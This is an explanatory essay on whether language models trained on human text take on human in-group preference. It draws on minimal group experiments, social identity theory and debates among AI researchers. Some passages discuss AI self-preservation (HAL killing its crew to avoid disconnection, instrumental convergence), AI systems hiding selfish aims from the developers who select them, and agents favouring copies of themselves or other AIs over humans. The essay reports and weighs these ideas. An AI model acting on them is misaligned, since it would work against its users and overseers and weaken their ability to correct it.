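# Whether AI systems trained on human data take on human in-group preference and tribalism

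## What human in-group preference is, and what it would mean for an AI to have it

In-group preference is the tendency to treat or judge members of one's own group better because they belong to it. The group may be a family, a nation, a party or a football club. In psychology, an in-group is a group that a person counts as their own, and an out-group is any group they count as other. Out-group hostility is the tendency to treat or judge people worse because they belong to another group. It often accompanies in-group preference, but either can occur without the other. For example, parents can spend more on their own children without wishing the neighbours' children any harm. Tribalism is the wider pattern in which in-group preference combines with loyalty, conformity and rivalry between groups.

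Many researchers trace these tendencies to human evolution. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no evolutionary past, but it learns from text that people write, including war memoirs, election leaflets and posts on fan forums. A program that learns to imitate such text might take on in-group preference itself, or it might learn only how people with that preference speak and act, without coming to share it. Part of the difficulty is that "having" a bias can mean anything from being able to describe it to giving something up to act on it.

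### Groups with nothing behind them

By the 1960s, one influential explanation of hostility between groups was that they want the same scarce things. Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist, had set groups of boys at holiday camps against each other in contests that only one side could win, and had broken up friendships simply by assigning the friends to opposing groups. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted that real conflicts of interest produce hostility but doubted that they are necessary for it.

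In 1969, Rabbie and Horwitz ran an early test of how little it takes for people to favour their own group. As Brown (2011) recounts in *Prejudice*, they randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren who were strangers to one another into "green" and "blue" groups and later asked them to rate each other. Before the ratings, some children learned that a coin toss would decide which group won transistor radios, and these children rated their own group more favourably. Children who shared only a colour seemed to show no such bias, so Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label alone was not enough to produce it. When they enlarged that part of the study, they found a bias there too.

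Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, removed even more of the usual features of a group. *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970, describes his first experiments. The participants, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, were 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 who already knew each other. They estimated the number of dots on a screen, and the experimenters then told each boy in private that he was, for instance, an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", but assigned the boys to these groups at random. A second experiment used a supposed preference for the paintings of Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky as the pretext. No boy knew who else was in his group.

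Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff tables. Each table listed pairs of amounts to award to two other boys, and he chose one pair. He knew the other boys only by code number and group, so friendship or an old quarrel could not explain a bias. Self-interest could not explain it either, because he could never award money to himself. Researchers call this design the minimal group experiment.

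One of the tables offered pairs of points for a Klee member and a Kandinsky member, running in single-point steps from 18–5 to 5–18. Every pair added up to 23, so the choice affected only how the points were divided. A large majority favoured their own group. Brown reports that the average choice of a boy in the Klee group lay between 14–9 and 13–10. This is a moderate preference, since a boy dividing the points as evenly as possible would have chosen 12–11 or 11–12, and one favouring his group as much as possible would have chosen 18–5.

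A second table is more revealing because its options differ in the total as well as the split. Here are seven of its thirteen options as a chooser in the Kandinsky group would see them.

| Own-group (Kandinsky) member gets | Other-group (Klee) member gets | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 17 | 21 | 38 | −4 |
| 15 | 17 | 32 | −2 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
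| 9 | 5 | 14 | +4 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

A chooser who wants the most points for his own group takes the top row, and so does one who wants the most for everybody. The bottom row appeals only to someone who cares about the gap between the two recipients. The average choice in the Kandinsky group fell between the 13–13 and 12–11 rows. The 12–11 row gives the chooser's fellow member 7 fewer points than the top row, and the two recipients 21 fewer in total, but it puts the fellow member one point ahead instead of six behind.

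Most of that sacrifice need not be favouritism, since anyone who wants equal shares also gives up 18 points to reach 13–13. Only the small further step past equality shows favouritism. To isolate it, the experimenters gave each participant every table at least twice, once with the group labels swapped. Someone who cares only about equality picks 13–13 both times, so a consistent difference between the two answers has to come from the labels. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) compared choices this way in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* and found that the largest joint total had no significant influence on how participants divided the money. The largest profit for their own group had some influence. The clearest influence was the largest difference between the groups, even when it meant giving up other advantages.

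Textbooks sometimes make this preference look stronger than it was. A psychology course from Lumen Learning illustrates it with a boy who gives 8 points to his own side and 3 to the other when he could have given both 13. The table does contain that pair, but the average choice was much less extreme. Tajfel and Turner counted fairness as an influential strategy alongside favouritism. A later experiment, *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, gave students a simpler choice between a competitive option, an equal one and one that maximised the total, and equality was more common than maximising. The minimal group experiment therefore shows some favouritism towards one's own group among people who also have a strong habit of sharing evenly.

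In some tables, both recipients belonged to the same group, so giving them more took nothing from the other group. Tajfel and Turner report that participants still came closer to the largest joint payoff when the two recipients were from their own group than when they were from the other. Withholding money from out-group members when no one in the in-group benefits looks more like mild out-group hostility than in-group preference.

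Critics suggested that because the experimenters had talked about groups, the participants guessed that they were supposed to act on them. Tajfel replied that this explanation was incomplete. Participants could equally have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to be fair, or to work together to get as much money as possible from the experimenters, so the critics still had to explain why competition between groups is so easy to set off. In interviews after the sessions, only a tiny minority showed some idea of the hypothesis, and they did not always conform to it. Tajfel's reply is persuasive about people, but the participants may still have drawn on a shared social script about how groups behave. That possibility matters more when the subject is a machine that has learned from text.

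Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, judge the minimal group effect relatively reliable and cite a 2025 study of 20 countries that found favouritism in every one, though of varying size. They also report that discrimination grows when experimenters let people believe they chose their group or prime them with loyalty and competition, and shrinks when experimenters stress equality.

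### Self-esteem and ancestry

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory on these results. They define a person's social identity as the part of their self-image that comes from the groups to which they feel they belong. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, that groups have good or bad reputations, and that a group's reputation depends on how it compares with other groups. People will therefore try to keep their own group ahead on whatever measure is available or, if they can't, leave for a better group. In the minimal group experiments the only measure was money, which would explain why participants gave up absolute gains for a lead. Lemyre and Smith (1985), in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested the role of self-esteem and found that discriminating between the groups restored it, while merely completing an experimental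 task did not. Tajfel and Turner add the condition that a person must have made the membership part of their self-concept, since being labelled a member by others is not enough.

In the evolutionary account that Lumen Learning gives, human ancestors lived in small groups that were often in conflict, and telling "us" from "them" probably helped to keep them safe and free from disease. Other versions put more weight on cooperation. Helping someone is more useful when they are likely to return the favour, and a member of one's own group is more likely to do so than a stranger, because the two will meet again and the member's reputation can be checked. Coalitions also matter, because someone who can quickly tell who will side with whom, and who stands by allies, does better in disputes than someone who acts alone. On this account, people have evolved to look for signs of alliance and will respond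 even to a weak one, such as a label handed out in a classroom. The minimal group results are consistent with this account but don't test it, because upbringing could produce the same choices. How much of the preference is innate remains in dispute.

The two accounts are compatible, since one describes a motive in the individual and the other describes how such a motive could have spread. Neither has an obvious counterpart in language models. They did not descend from anything that fought or traded favours, and nobody has shown that they have self-esteem to protect. If a model favours a group, the first place to look for a cause is its training.

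### How developers make a language model

A language model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 124 million of them, and its successor GPT-3 has 175 billion. Developers run text, much of it from the web, through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. An automatic procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to make the token the author wrote more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. This first stage produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has not been trained to be helpful or polite.

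This procedure rewards accurate prediction of what people write, whether or not it is fair. If people tend to follow "we are" with praise and "they are" with complaint, an accurate predictor has to do the same. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, found this pattern in four collections of web text that developers commonly use for training.

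A base model that receives a question may continue with five more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. To make it a better assistant, developers train it further, first on examples of requests with suitable responses (instruction tuning) and often then on raters' judgements about which of two answers is better (preference tuning). Most people who use chatbots have only used these tuned models. Tuning is a second way for human attitudes to influence a model. Raters may reward answers that flatter their own side, or they may mark down open favouritism and so train it out of the model's text. Hu and colleagues found that preference-tuned models tended to show less us-and-them bias than base models did.

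Neither stage clearly gives the model a group of its own. When a base model continues a sentence that begins "We are", the "we" may be a law firm, a church choir or an army, depending on the preceding words, and in the next passage it may be the opposing army. By contrast, each boy in Tajfel's experiment knew which group was his and stayed in it throughout. Some prompts assign a model a nationality or a party, which gives it at least a nominal in-group, but it is a separate question whether that label plays the role that a self-concept plays in Tajfel and Turner's theory.

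### Four levels of transfer

Transfer, the passing of a human tendency into an AI system, can occur at the level of knowledge, expression, choice or value.

At the level of knowledge, the model can describe tribalism and predict its effects. For example, a capable model can predict that a boy in the Klee group, given a payoff table, will probably favour other Klee members. A historian of feuds can make similar predictions without taking a side.

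A model expresses in-group preference when it writes more warmly about "us" than about "them" without being asked to. Hu and colleagues measured this by having models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are" and comparing the tone of the results. Nearly all the base models completed the "We are" sentences more favourably.

A model shows transfer at the level of choice when it makes a decision that favours a group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a minimal group experiment on agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions. The agents gave more points to members of their own arbitrary group, except when the experimenters told them the other group was human.

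Value is the most demanding level. Here the model would pursue its group's advantage across many situations, with no prompt that mentions groups. Suppose a company lets a model handle its purchasing, and the model steers contracts towards suppliers that run the same model. Moved to hiring, it shortlists applicants who used that model to write their letters. If it kept favouring its group when the instructions changed and when the favouritism made its own work worse, this pattern would be evidence of a value. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested for anything like it.

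Evidence for one level does not establish the next. Any model that predicts human writing well will have some knowledge of tribalism. Expressing in-group preference is also weaker evidence of acting on it than it may seem. One sentence that Hu and colleagues collected from a version of GPT-2 introduces "a group of talented young people", which reads like advertising copy. Organisations often begin descriptions of themselves on the web with "we are", so a warm tone may partly reflect who writes in the first person plural. A model that reproduces this tone need not be disposed to give that group more money.

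Choices that favor an in-group may not show that the chooser values it, because participants may be doing what they think the experimenters want. This objection was raised against Tajfel's experiments, and it is stronger when the participants are language models. A prompt that consists of two group labels and a payoff table gives a model little else to respond to, and training on text is training to produce the expected continuation. Wang and colleagues call their agents' bias intrinsic, and they explain its disappearance when the agents face humans by a separate norm, also learned from human data, that suppresses it. That may be right, but a preference that vanishes when the description of the other group changes could equally be a reaction to the wording, and the allocation results alone are consistent with both explanations.

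A tuned model may also favour one group when it allocates money or ranks candidates, even though its prose has become even-handed, because raters who compare single answers mostly see prose. A slight bias of the kind Tajfel measured, a point or two past equality, appears only when someone swaps the group labels and adds up many decisions.

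## Arguments over whether evolved motives pass through human data

Writers disagree about whether to expect language models to have evolved human motives such as in-group preference. Some expect AI to lack these motives because it has no evolved ancestors, while others expect it to learn them from the text that people write. Most of them discuss selfishness, dominance and self-preservation rather than in-group preference, and an argument that works for one motive may not work for another.

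### No natural selection, no drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in their 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator" that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate.

1. Intelligence helps its owner to reach goals but does not supply the goals.
2. Animals have a survival instinct, and some have a drive to dominate, because natural selection favoured ancestors with those traits.
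3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore AI systems have neither a survival instinct nor a drive to dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun compare intelligent animals to argue that intelligence alone does not produce a drive for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

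The comparison supports the claim about dominance but provides little evidence about in-group preference, because an animal or a machine can favour its own group without wanting to dominate anyone. Female elephants that cooperate closely with their own herd, for example, may well treat its members better than strangers.

The argument also assumes that natural selection is the only way to get drives. Without that assumption, if natural selection gave animals their drives, it follows only that AI did not get drives in that way, not that it has none. People acquire some loyalties and hatreds by learning. Someone who marries into a feuding family, for example, can learn to share its hatred of the other family.

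Zador and LeCun's argument covers only direct inheritance, the way animals get their drives. They do not consider systems that learn by imitating people, as language models do, so their argument leaves open whether AI could acquire such drives that way.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, mention but do not pursue another way an AI could come to have such motives. A system with almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a capable system might seek both without any instinct to do so. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. It could explain why an AI prefers partners who can return a favour, but not why it would favour an arbitrary group, since a member of the Klee group who gives points to an anonymous fellow member gets nothing back.

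Maarten Boudry restated the case against evolved drives in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026). HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of its crew to avoid being disconnected. Boudry argues that real AI systems will not develop instincts for selfishness and self-preservation unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. He compares current AI development to the domestication of animals, because developers decide which systems have successors and choose cooperative, friendly and obedient ones.

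This version is more careful than saying that AI has undergone no selection. Developers do select among AI systems, and Boudry claims only that they don't select for the traits that would produce selfishness. But he too looks for the source of selfish instincts in the way systems evolve. He allows that the computer HAL may want to survive or may only be performing the wish convincingly. A language model that has learned from stories about pleading computers could give the same performance without any evolved instinct.

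### Learning motives from text

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, argued the opposite in January 2025 in *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*. He describes training a base model as a kind of distillation, which in machine learning means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. Here the teachers are people, and they supply less information than a teacher model would, because a text contains the words its author chose but not the probabilities of the words the author considered and rejected.

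1. Evolution shaped people to look after themselves and their relatives, and to cooperate with others mainly when both sides gain.
2. These motives affect what people write.
3. To predict the writing well, a model has to reproduce the processes that produced it, including the motives.
4. Therefore a model that predicts human writing well learns evolved human motives.

Dearnaley words the conclusion more cautiously. He holds that a base model picks up the *capability* for power-seeking, deceit, laziness and greed. A model can have the capability without the motive, just as an honest actor can play a swindler. In-group preference is not on his list, but it would fit easily, because people who favour relatives and allies write a good deal about them.

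The argument that evolved motives pass through human data depends mostly on the claim that predicting people requires reproducing their motives. A LessWrong contributor defends this claim in *difficulties in making powerful aligned ai*, arguing that a good model of people writing has to simulate most of their deliberate thinking and also their emotions. The contributor's example is a chatbot that told a reporter, after a long and intimate conversation, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

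That is a vivid case of expression, but a model can write a declaration of love because such declarations follow conversations like that one. Some of what models write about groups comes from much simpler patterns. A program can learn that "proud" often follows "we are" without representing pride. But to continue an argument between two rival supporters over several pages, a model has to keep track of who backs which club and what each would take as an insult. The better models become at such texts, the more plausible it is that they represent human motives in detail. Such representation is transfer at the level of knowledge, which does not by itself establish transfer at the level of choice or value.

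There is some evidence that writing about a motive influences what a model later writes about it. In the comments on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), one reader recalled a paper that blamed language models' power-seeking mainly on science fiction and discussions of AI safety. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought this was probably Anthropic's paper on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a given output. He said the researchers had found science fiction and safety discussions among the influential examples when they asked a model about topics like power-seeking, but had not claimed to find its main cause. This supports the idea that models draw on relevant text, but leaves open whether they adopt the motives in it.

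Even if models do adopt the motives of the people whose writing they are trained on, they should adopt impartial and universalist motives as well as tribal ones. Humans wrote war memoirs and election leaflets, but they also wrote abolitionist pamphlets, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and appeals for earthquake victims on the other side of the world.

People disagree about how universalist values arose. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that people learn much of their morality from culture rather than from innate social instincts. The commenter's main example is utilitarianism, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally. The commenter says very few people thought this way before the 18th century, but some now find the idea very compelling because they have lived with it for long enough.

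Byrnes replies that this overstates the distance between universalism and human nature. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, often for distant strangers, draws mostly on innate compassion, and xenophobia also draws on something innate. By contrast, nobody campaigns over whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves, because no human instinct makes anyone care.

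The distillation argument does not depend on how much of human morality the genome can specify. If universalism is a cultural invention, a model can learn it from the text that spread it. If it grows out of evolved compassion, it is one of the evolved motives that affect what people write. In both cases, the argument implies that a model will learn a mixture of universalism and in-group preference.

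How much in-group preference passes into training data is hard to guess, because text records behaviour unevenly. A manager who always hires his cousins is unlikely to publish a defence of the practice, so the written record may make people look fairer than they are. A football forum may make people look more tribal than they are, because it records supporters at their most heated and leaves out the rest of their week.

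Dearnaley's proposed remedy also shows how much the choice of training examples matters. He would add perhaps a trillion tokens of artificial text in which AI characters care only about human welfare. People in the training text would still behave as people do, so that the model could understand them. Developers would then only have to teach the model that it is one of the AIs. If this worked, the model would understand tribalism without acting on it. It would also have learned a sharp division between humans and AIs, with AIs as the helpers.

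### Predicting a motive and having one

A base model has to continue text by both tribal and impartial authors, so the group its "we" refers to changes from text to text. It will finish a post by a supporter of Celtic, a Glasgow football club, as a Celtic supporter, and a post by a supporter of the rival club Rangers as a Rangers supporter. It makes the most sense to conclude that the model has learned about all these motives and expresses whichever one fits the text so far. If predicting a loyalty meant having it, the model would be loyal to both clubs and also to a pacifist group that disapproves of competition. Its later conduct depends on which character becomes its usual one during tuning.

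This reply shows that the motives in the training text cannot all be the model's own, but some of them still could be. The distillation argument is also stronger for in-group preference than for loyalty to a particular club, because people with opposing loyalties share the preference. Celtic and Rangers supporters, for example, both favour their own club. A model that takes on one character after another may never settle on a group and still, in nearly every role, favour whichever group the character belongs to. Over many texts, the particular loyalties would cancel out, leaving the habit of taking sides.

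Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gives a more technical account of why imitation in a language model differs from imitation in a person. In the 2023 post, Byrnes points out that a person perceives someone else's action as sights and sounds but must send commands to their own muscles to copy it, and there is no simple translation from one to the other. He argues that people imitate when they want to, because imitation has brought them rewards in the past. A base model imitates without any such desire, because it outputs the text it predicts.

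He adds that brains keep expectations and desires separate, so someone can expect rain and want sunshine. He sees no clear difference in a base model between expecting the next token to be "a" and wanting it to be "a". If he is right, the question of whether a base model "really wants" its group to win may have no good answer, because the model has nothing distinct from its predictions that could count as a desire.

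The bias can still do harm. A person can predict what a bigot will say without saying it, but a base model generates text from its predictions, so the writer's in-group preference passes into the output without any wish to favour a group. Byrnes's distinction weakens the case that models adopt this preference as a value, but it implies that they express it almost automatically.

Two commenters on the post doubted that human minds are so different from language models. Kaj Sotala agreed that people have a system of desires that a language model lacks, but argued that prediction and desire are often mixed in people too. He quoted an account from police and military psychology of officers so focused on possibly having to shoot that they fired after the suspect had surrendered, acting out what they had pictured even though they didn't want to. Sotala suggested that much human behaviour follows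 from a person's prediction of what someone like them would do. This would explain why a new self-description in therapy, such as "I didn't have the right tools" instead of "I was lazy", can change how a person acts.

Sotala's suggestion can also be applied to groups. A lifelong party voter may vote less because they want the party to win that election than because they have a settled idea of what people like them do. If much of human tribalism works this way, a model with a persona works more like a human than Byrnes's contrast implies. Sotala gives only examples, though, and they do not show how much of tribalism works this way.

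Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the essay that Byrnes was criticising, denied that brains draw a clean line between beliefs and desires, and she did not see why the differences Byrnes listed should matter for safety. Byrnes told Sotala that asking whether the brain contains a component like a language model is not very helpful, because what matters is how the whole system works. He worried that people would find reasons to trust language models, add a lot of trial-and-error learning to make them more powerful, and forget that those reasons no longer applied.

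That worry is relevant to tuning, which often uses reinforcement learning to make a model more likely to repeat rewarded outputs. Byrnes accepts that a tuned model no longer simply outputs the text it predicts. In 2023 he still thought that most of its behavioural inclinations came from the first stage of training. On this view, tuning mostly selects from characters that the base model can already play, including an even-handed assistant. A drive that survives from the first stage might also be quite unlike a human one. Sam Marks, another commenter, gives the example of a drive to produce plausible web text.

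By 2025, in the discussion under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes described the language models of the day as basically fine, and said this was mainly because they imitated people. He expected later systems to be shaped more by reinforcement learning and less by imitation. The commenter who stressed culture was more hopeful, and would rather be ruled by something with the morality of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, than by a person picked at random.

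Both treat human text as a source of decent behaviour, the opposite of Dearnaley's view. If Byrnes is right about the trend, later systems might lose some of the fairness they learned from people along with some of the favouritism.

If tuning can select the character, developers have to decide which human values to reinforce. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask whether AI should copy values that evolution explains. Suppose you learn that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill because it favours values that help people reproduce, whether or not those values are correct. Some philosophers apply this argument only to egoistic values or to favouritism towards one's own species, and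 not to impartial benevolence. Others apply it to all moral values, in which case the argument gives no reason to prefer an impartial AI to a tribal one. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial.

### Selection among AI systems

Selfishness or favouritism in AI systems could also have sources other than human text. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will make AI systems selfish, whatever data they learn from. As Boudry and Friederich explain, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers retain and copy features of the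 successful ones.

Hendrycks's other main premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Animals do help each other, but mostly when they are related or when the help is likely to be returned. He thinks these exceptions are unlikely to apply to AI systems that are better than people at every kind of thinking. He concludes that the most selfish and ruthless systems will spread.

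Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet it has produced meek and obedient animals, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Hendrycks's argument from selection to selfishness requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. At present people do choose them, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete.

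AI development also differs from biological evolution in that developers borrow improvements from one another's systems and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals inherit mostly from their parents and their lineages change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way, and that foresight weakens it even more than borrowing does.

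Domestication does not guarantee a gentle result. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Commercial selection might also encourage partisanship without any company intending it. If customers prefer assistants that agree with them, an assistant that takes its user's side against other groups may sell better than a fair one. Boudry himself remarks that ChatGPT's developers have selected for obedience to the point of obsequiousness. But an assistant that backs one party for one user and its rival for another has learned to please its users rather than to favour a group of its own.

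Hendrycks's argument might still work if an AI understood how people were selecting and hid its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so the explanation risks being circular. This answer is weaker for a system that learned from human writing, because imitation might supply the initial selfishness, and developers who judged only by behaviour could then keep the systems that hid it best. The distillation and selection arguments are therefore stronger in combination. Boudry and Friederich's other answer still applies. Natural selection would be responsible only if the hidden trait grew over many generations of systems without the developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

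They do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could take over if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and to compete for money and computing power. Such systems would resemble domestic animals that have gone feral. Even then, systems with enough foresight might plan their own development.

Blind selection could lead fairly directly to in-group preference. An animal that helps its relatives helps to spread the genes they share, and a program that helped exact copies of itself would help to spread its own design in the same way. It could come to favour systems of the same make as its in-group without training on any text about human groups. This extends the theory of kin selection to a case that nobody has observed, although researchers have simulated the evolution of prejudice in much simpler agents.

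Marks suggests a way AI systems could develop in-group preference without selection. In his comment on the 2023 post by Byrnes, he guesses that people come to value cooperation with one another partly because they have to deal with many others of similar ability. AI systems will deal with many other AI systems, so if the analogy holds, they would come to care about each other and not about humans. Marks says he is unsure of the analogy. His suggestion also requires that these dealings change the system. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can't form lasting values from later encounters, so developers would have to include such encounters in its training or let it keep learning while people use it.

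### What an experiment should find

If Zador and LeCun's reasoning extended to in-group preference, swapping the group labels "Klee" and "Kandinsky" would make no consistent difference to the choices of a language model given the payoff tables from the minimal group experiment. Wang and colleagues have found agents that favour their own arbitrary group, so this broad prediction is wrong about models' choices. No such result can refute the narrower claim that AI does not inherit drives by descent, because a model trained on human text might have learned the bias from the text. To test for a source other than imitation, researchers need systems that have never seen human data.

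If the distillation argument is right, the bias should follow the training text. A model trained mostly on partisan forums should show more favouritism than one trained in the same way but mostly on appeals to help strangers. Models that predict people better should also choose more as people do. When dividing 23 points, they should give their own group a small lead rather than the largest possible one, because a model that has learned human favouritism should also have learned the human habit of sharing evenly. A bias much stronger than that of the people who wrote the text would need further explanation.

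If a model can predict a motive without having it, its in-group bias should depend on the persona it is playing. Giving it a new persona should immediately shift the favouritism to that persona's group, without retraining, and asking it to act as a neutral judge should remove most of it. Two models fine-tuned differently from the same base model could behave quite differently. A model that kept favouring the same group under every persona, even when this made its work worse, would be strong evidence against this view.

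Selection among AI systems should change their in-group bias over successive generations of models, even if the training text stayed the same. The direction of the change would depend on what helped a system to survive. Selection by customers would favour bias toward the user's group, while blind competition would favour bias toward copies of the system itself. A test of a single model cannot detect such a trend.

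Several of these predictions overlap. A tuned model that gives its assigned group two extra points may have absorbed a human motive, may be playing a character, or may be doing what pleased earlier users. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the training text, the tuning and the persona one at a time.

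## How much of human in-group preference is innate

How much in-group preference a language model could learn from text depends partly on where people get it. If Rangers supporters dislike Celtic supporters because of what they heard at home, at school and in the stands, a model can learn from much of the same material, because people write it down. But people may also inherit a reward circuit in the brain that makes being accepted by a group feel good. Text contains many descriptions of that feeling but not the circuit. A model could therefore learn how a lonely newcomer behaves after joining a team without its training making membership rewarding for the model itself. According to the distillation argument, a model would still learn the motive from its effects on what people write. Even so, it would have to infer from writing a motive that a child feels directly.

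### Whether genes can specify a value

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot directly specify most human values and biases. He compares genes to developers who want an AI system to value trees. The system will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand where in the network that concept will be, so the developers can't write a program in advance that finds it and attaches a value to it. Turner thinks genes face the same problem with the concept of death.

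1. People learn the concept of death, and the brain cells that encode it probably differ from one person to the next.
2. Genes cannot contain instructions for connecting those particular cells to a fear response, because the location of the cells depends on later learning.
3. The same is true of other abstract concepts, such as family, social status and cheating on a partner.
4. Therefore genes influence most values indirectly, through fairly simple circuits and a capacity to learn.

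Turner makes an exception for the senses, because their signals enter every brain by the same route. Genes could connect cells in the eye to a crude detector of cute faces and make its activity pleasant. By this reasoning, the concept of "my group" is much more like the concept of death than like a cute face. A group may be a parish, a regiment or a chess club, and these have no visual feature in common.

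One objection is that a concept might form in roughly the same place in most brains, where an innate circuit could find it. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. If concern for others depended on a circuit that needed the concept of a person to be in the usual place, people born blind would lose whatever that circuit contributed. He concludes that such a circuit probably doesn't exist, or at least doesn't matter much.

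Genes may not need to encode a concept of the in-group if a simple cue usually identifies its members. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving object it sees, which is nearly always its mother, so it doesn't need an innate concept of a mother. A liking for familiar voices and faces could work similarly in humans, usually leading a baby to prefer its own people without any gene specifying who they are.

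Turner accepts that natural selection favoured people who care more about their in-group. He disputes only that genes could produce this preference by detecting when someone thinks about their in-group and rewarding that thought.

### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised this argument in an October 2022 critique of shard theory, which Turner had developed with the computer scientist Quintin Pope. According to shard theory, human values are learned tendencies that develop from crude innate rewards and become active in particular situations. Miller pointed out that genes build hearts and retinas without having any access to the finished organs. Genetic variants produce slightly different organs, and the variants that work better spread. He saw no reason why the same process could not produce complex values.

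A commenter replied that Miller had answered a question about evolution when Turner was asking about development. Selection can favour people who avoid death, but a child still has to acquire a fear of it somehow. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but not with an abstract fear of death or a desire for banknotes.

Miller's main evidence is the heritability of values. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that is due to genetic differences, *h*² = *V*(genetic) / *V*(total), and researchers often estimate it by comparing identical and fraternal twins. If scores on a political questionnaire have a variance of 100 and genetic differences account for 40 of that, the heritability is 0.4. This figure describes differences among people, so it does not mean that 40% of any one person's politics comes from their genes.

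Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering more than 14 million pairs, in which the average heritability across 17,804 traits was 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. These include social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, which is one of the traits on his list closest to tribalism. He also notes that the heritability of many traits rises with age, and thinks this counts against the theory that genes mostly supply simple rewards at birth.

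Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, finds these results unsurprising. He imagines a girl named Alice whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but who never hears such ideas in her sheltered childhood. When she encounters them as an adult, they appeal to her. Her genes have affected her politics without encoding any political idea, and their effect appears only after she hears the ideas. Pope also accepted substantial heritability and guessed that genetics explained roughly half the variation in a given trait, including values.

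Heritability is even less informative about a tendency that nearly everyone shares. People have two hands because of their genes, but the heritability of hand number is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness. Similarly, twin studies can help explain why one person is more partisan than another, but not why people in general favour their own group. They also usually compare people within one culture, so they miss whatever that culture teaches everybody. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, object more broadly that heritability is a correlation and does not measure how much nature contributes relative to nurture.

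Turner's argument makes it unlikely that people inherit a ready-made rule to favour the in-group, and Miller's figures do not show that they do. But the figures make it hard to believe that culture alone determines how strongly each person holds such attitudes. Both the argument and the figures are compatible with people learning the preference with the help of simple innate rewards.

### Infants and native speakers

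Infants have had little time to learn about group conflicts, so a preference for their own group at that age would be better evidence of something innate. In *The native language of social cognition* (2007), Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke tested whether infants prefer people who speak their native language. They showed 24 six-month-olds from English-speaking homes films of two women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. Both women were bilingual, so the experimenters could swap the languages between them to rule out a preference for one face. The women then appeared side by side, smiling and silent. On average, the infants spent 61% of their looking time on the woman who had spoken English, and 19 of the 24 looked longer at her.

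Infants in Boston and Paris also looked longer at a speaker with a native accent than at one with a foreign accent, though the preference was smaller, at 56.5%. In another experiment, infants preferred a woman whose speech was played normally to one whose speech was played backwards. The preference disappeared when moving shapes replaced the women, so the infants were not just looking at whatever had appeared alongside normal speech.

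Sixteen ten-month-olds in Boston and 16 in Paris watched films in which an English speaker and a French speaker silently offered them identical toys. When real toys then appeared on the table in front of the screen, the infants in Boston reached more often for the English speaker's toy, and those in Paris for the French speaker's. Five-year-olds in Boston preferred an English speaker to a French speaker as a friend, and an American accent to a French one, but each preference was tested with only eight children. Another eight children answered 87% of questions about the accented speech correctly, so difficulty understanding it probably does not explain the preference for the American accent.

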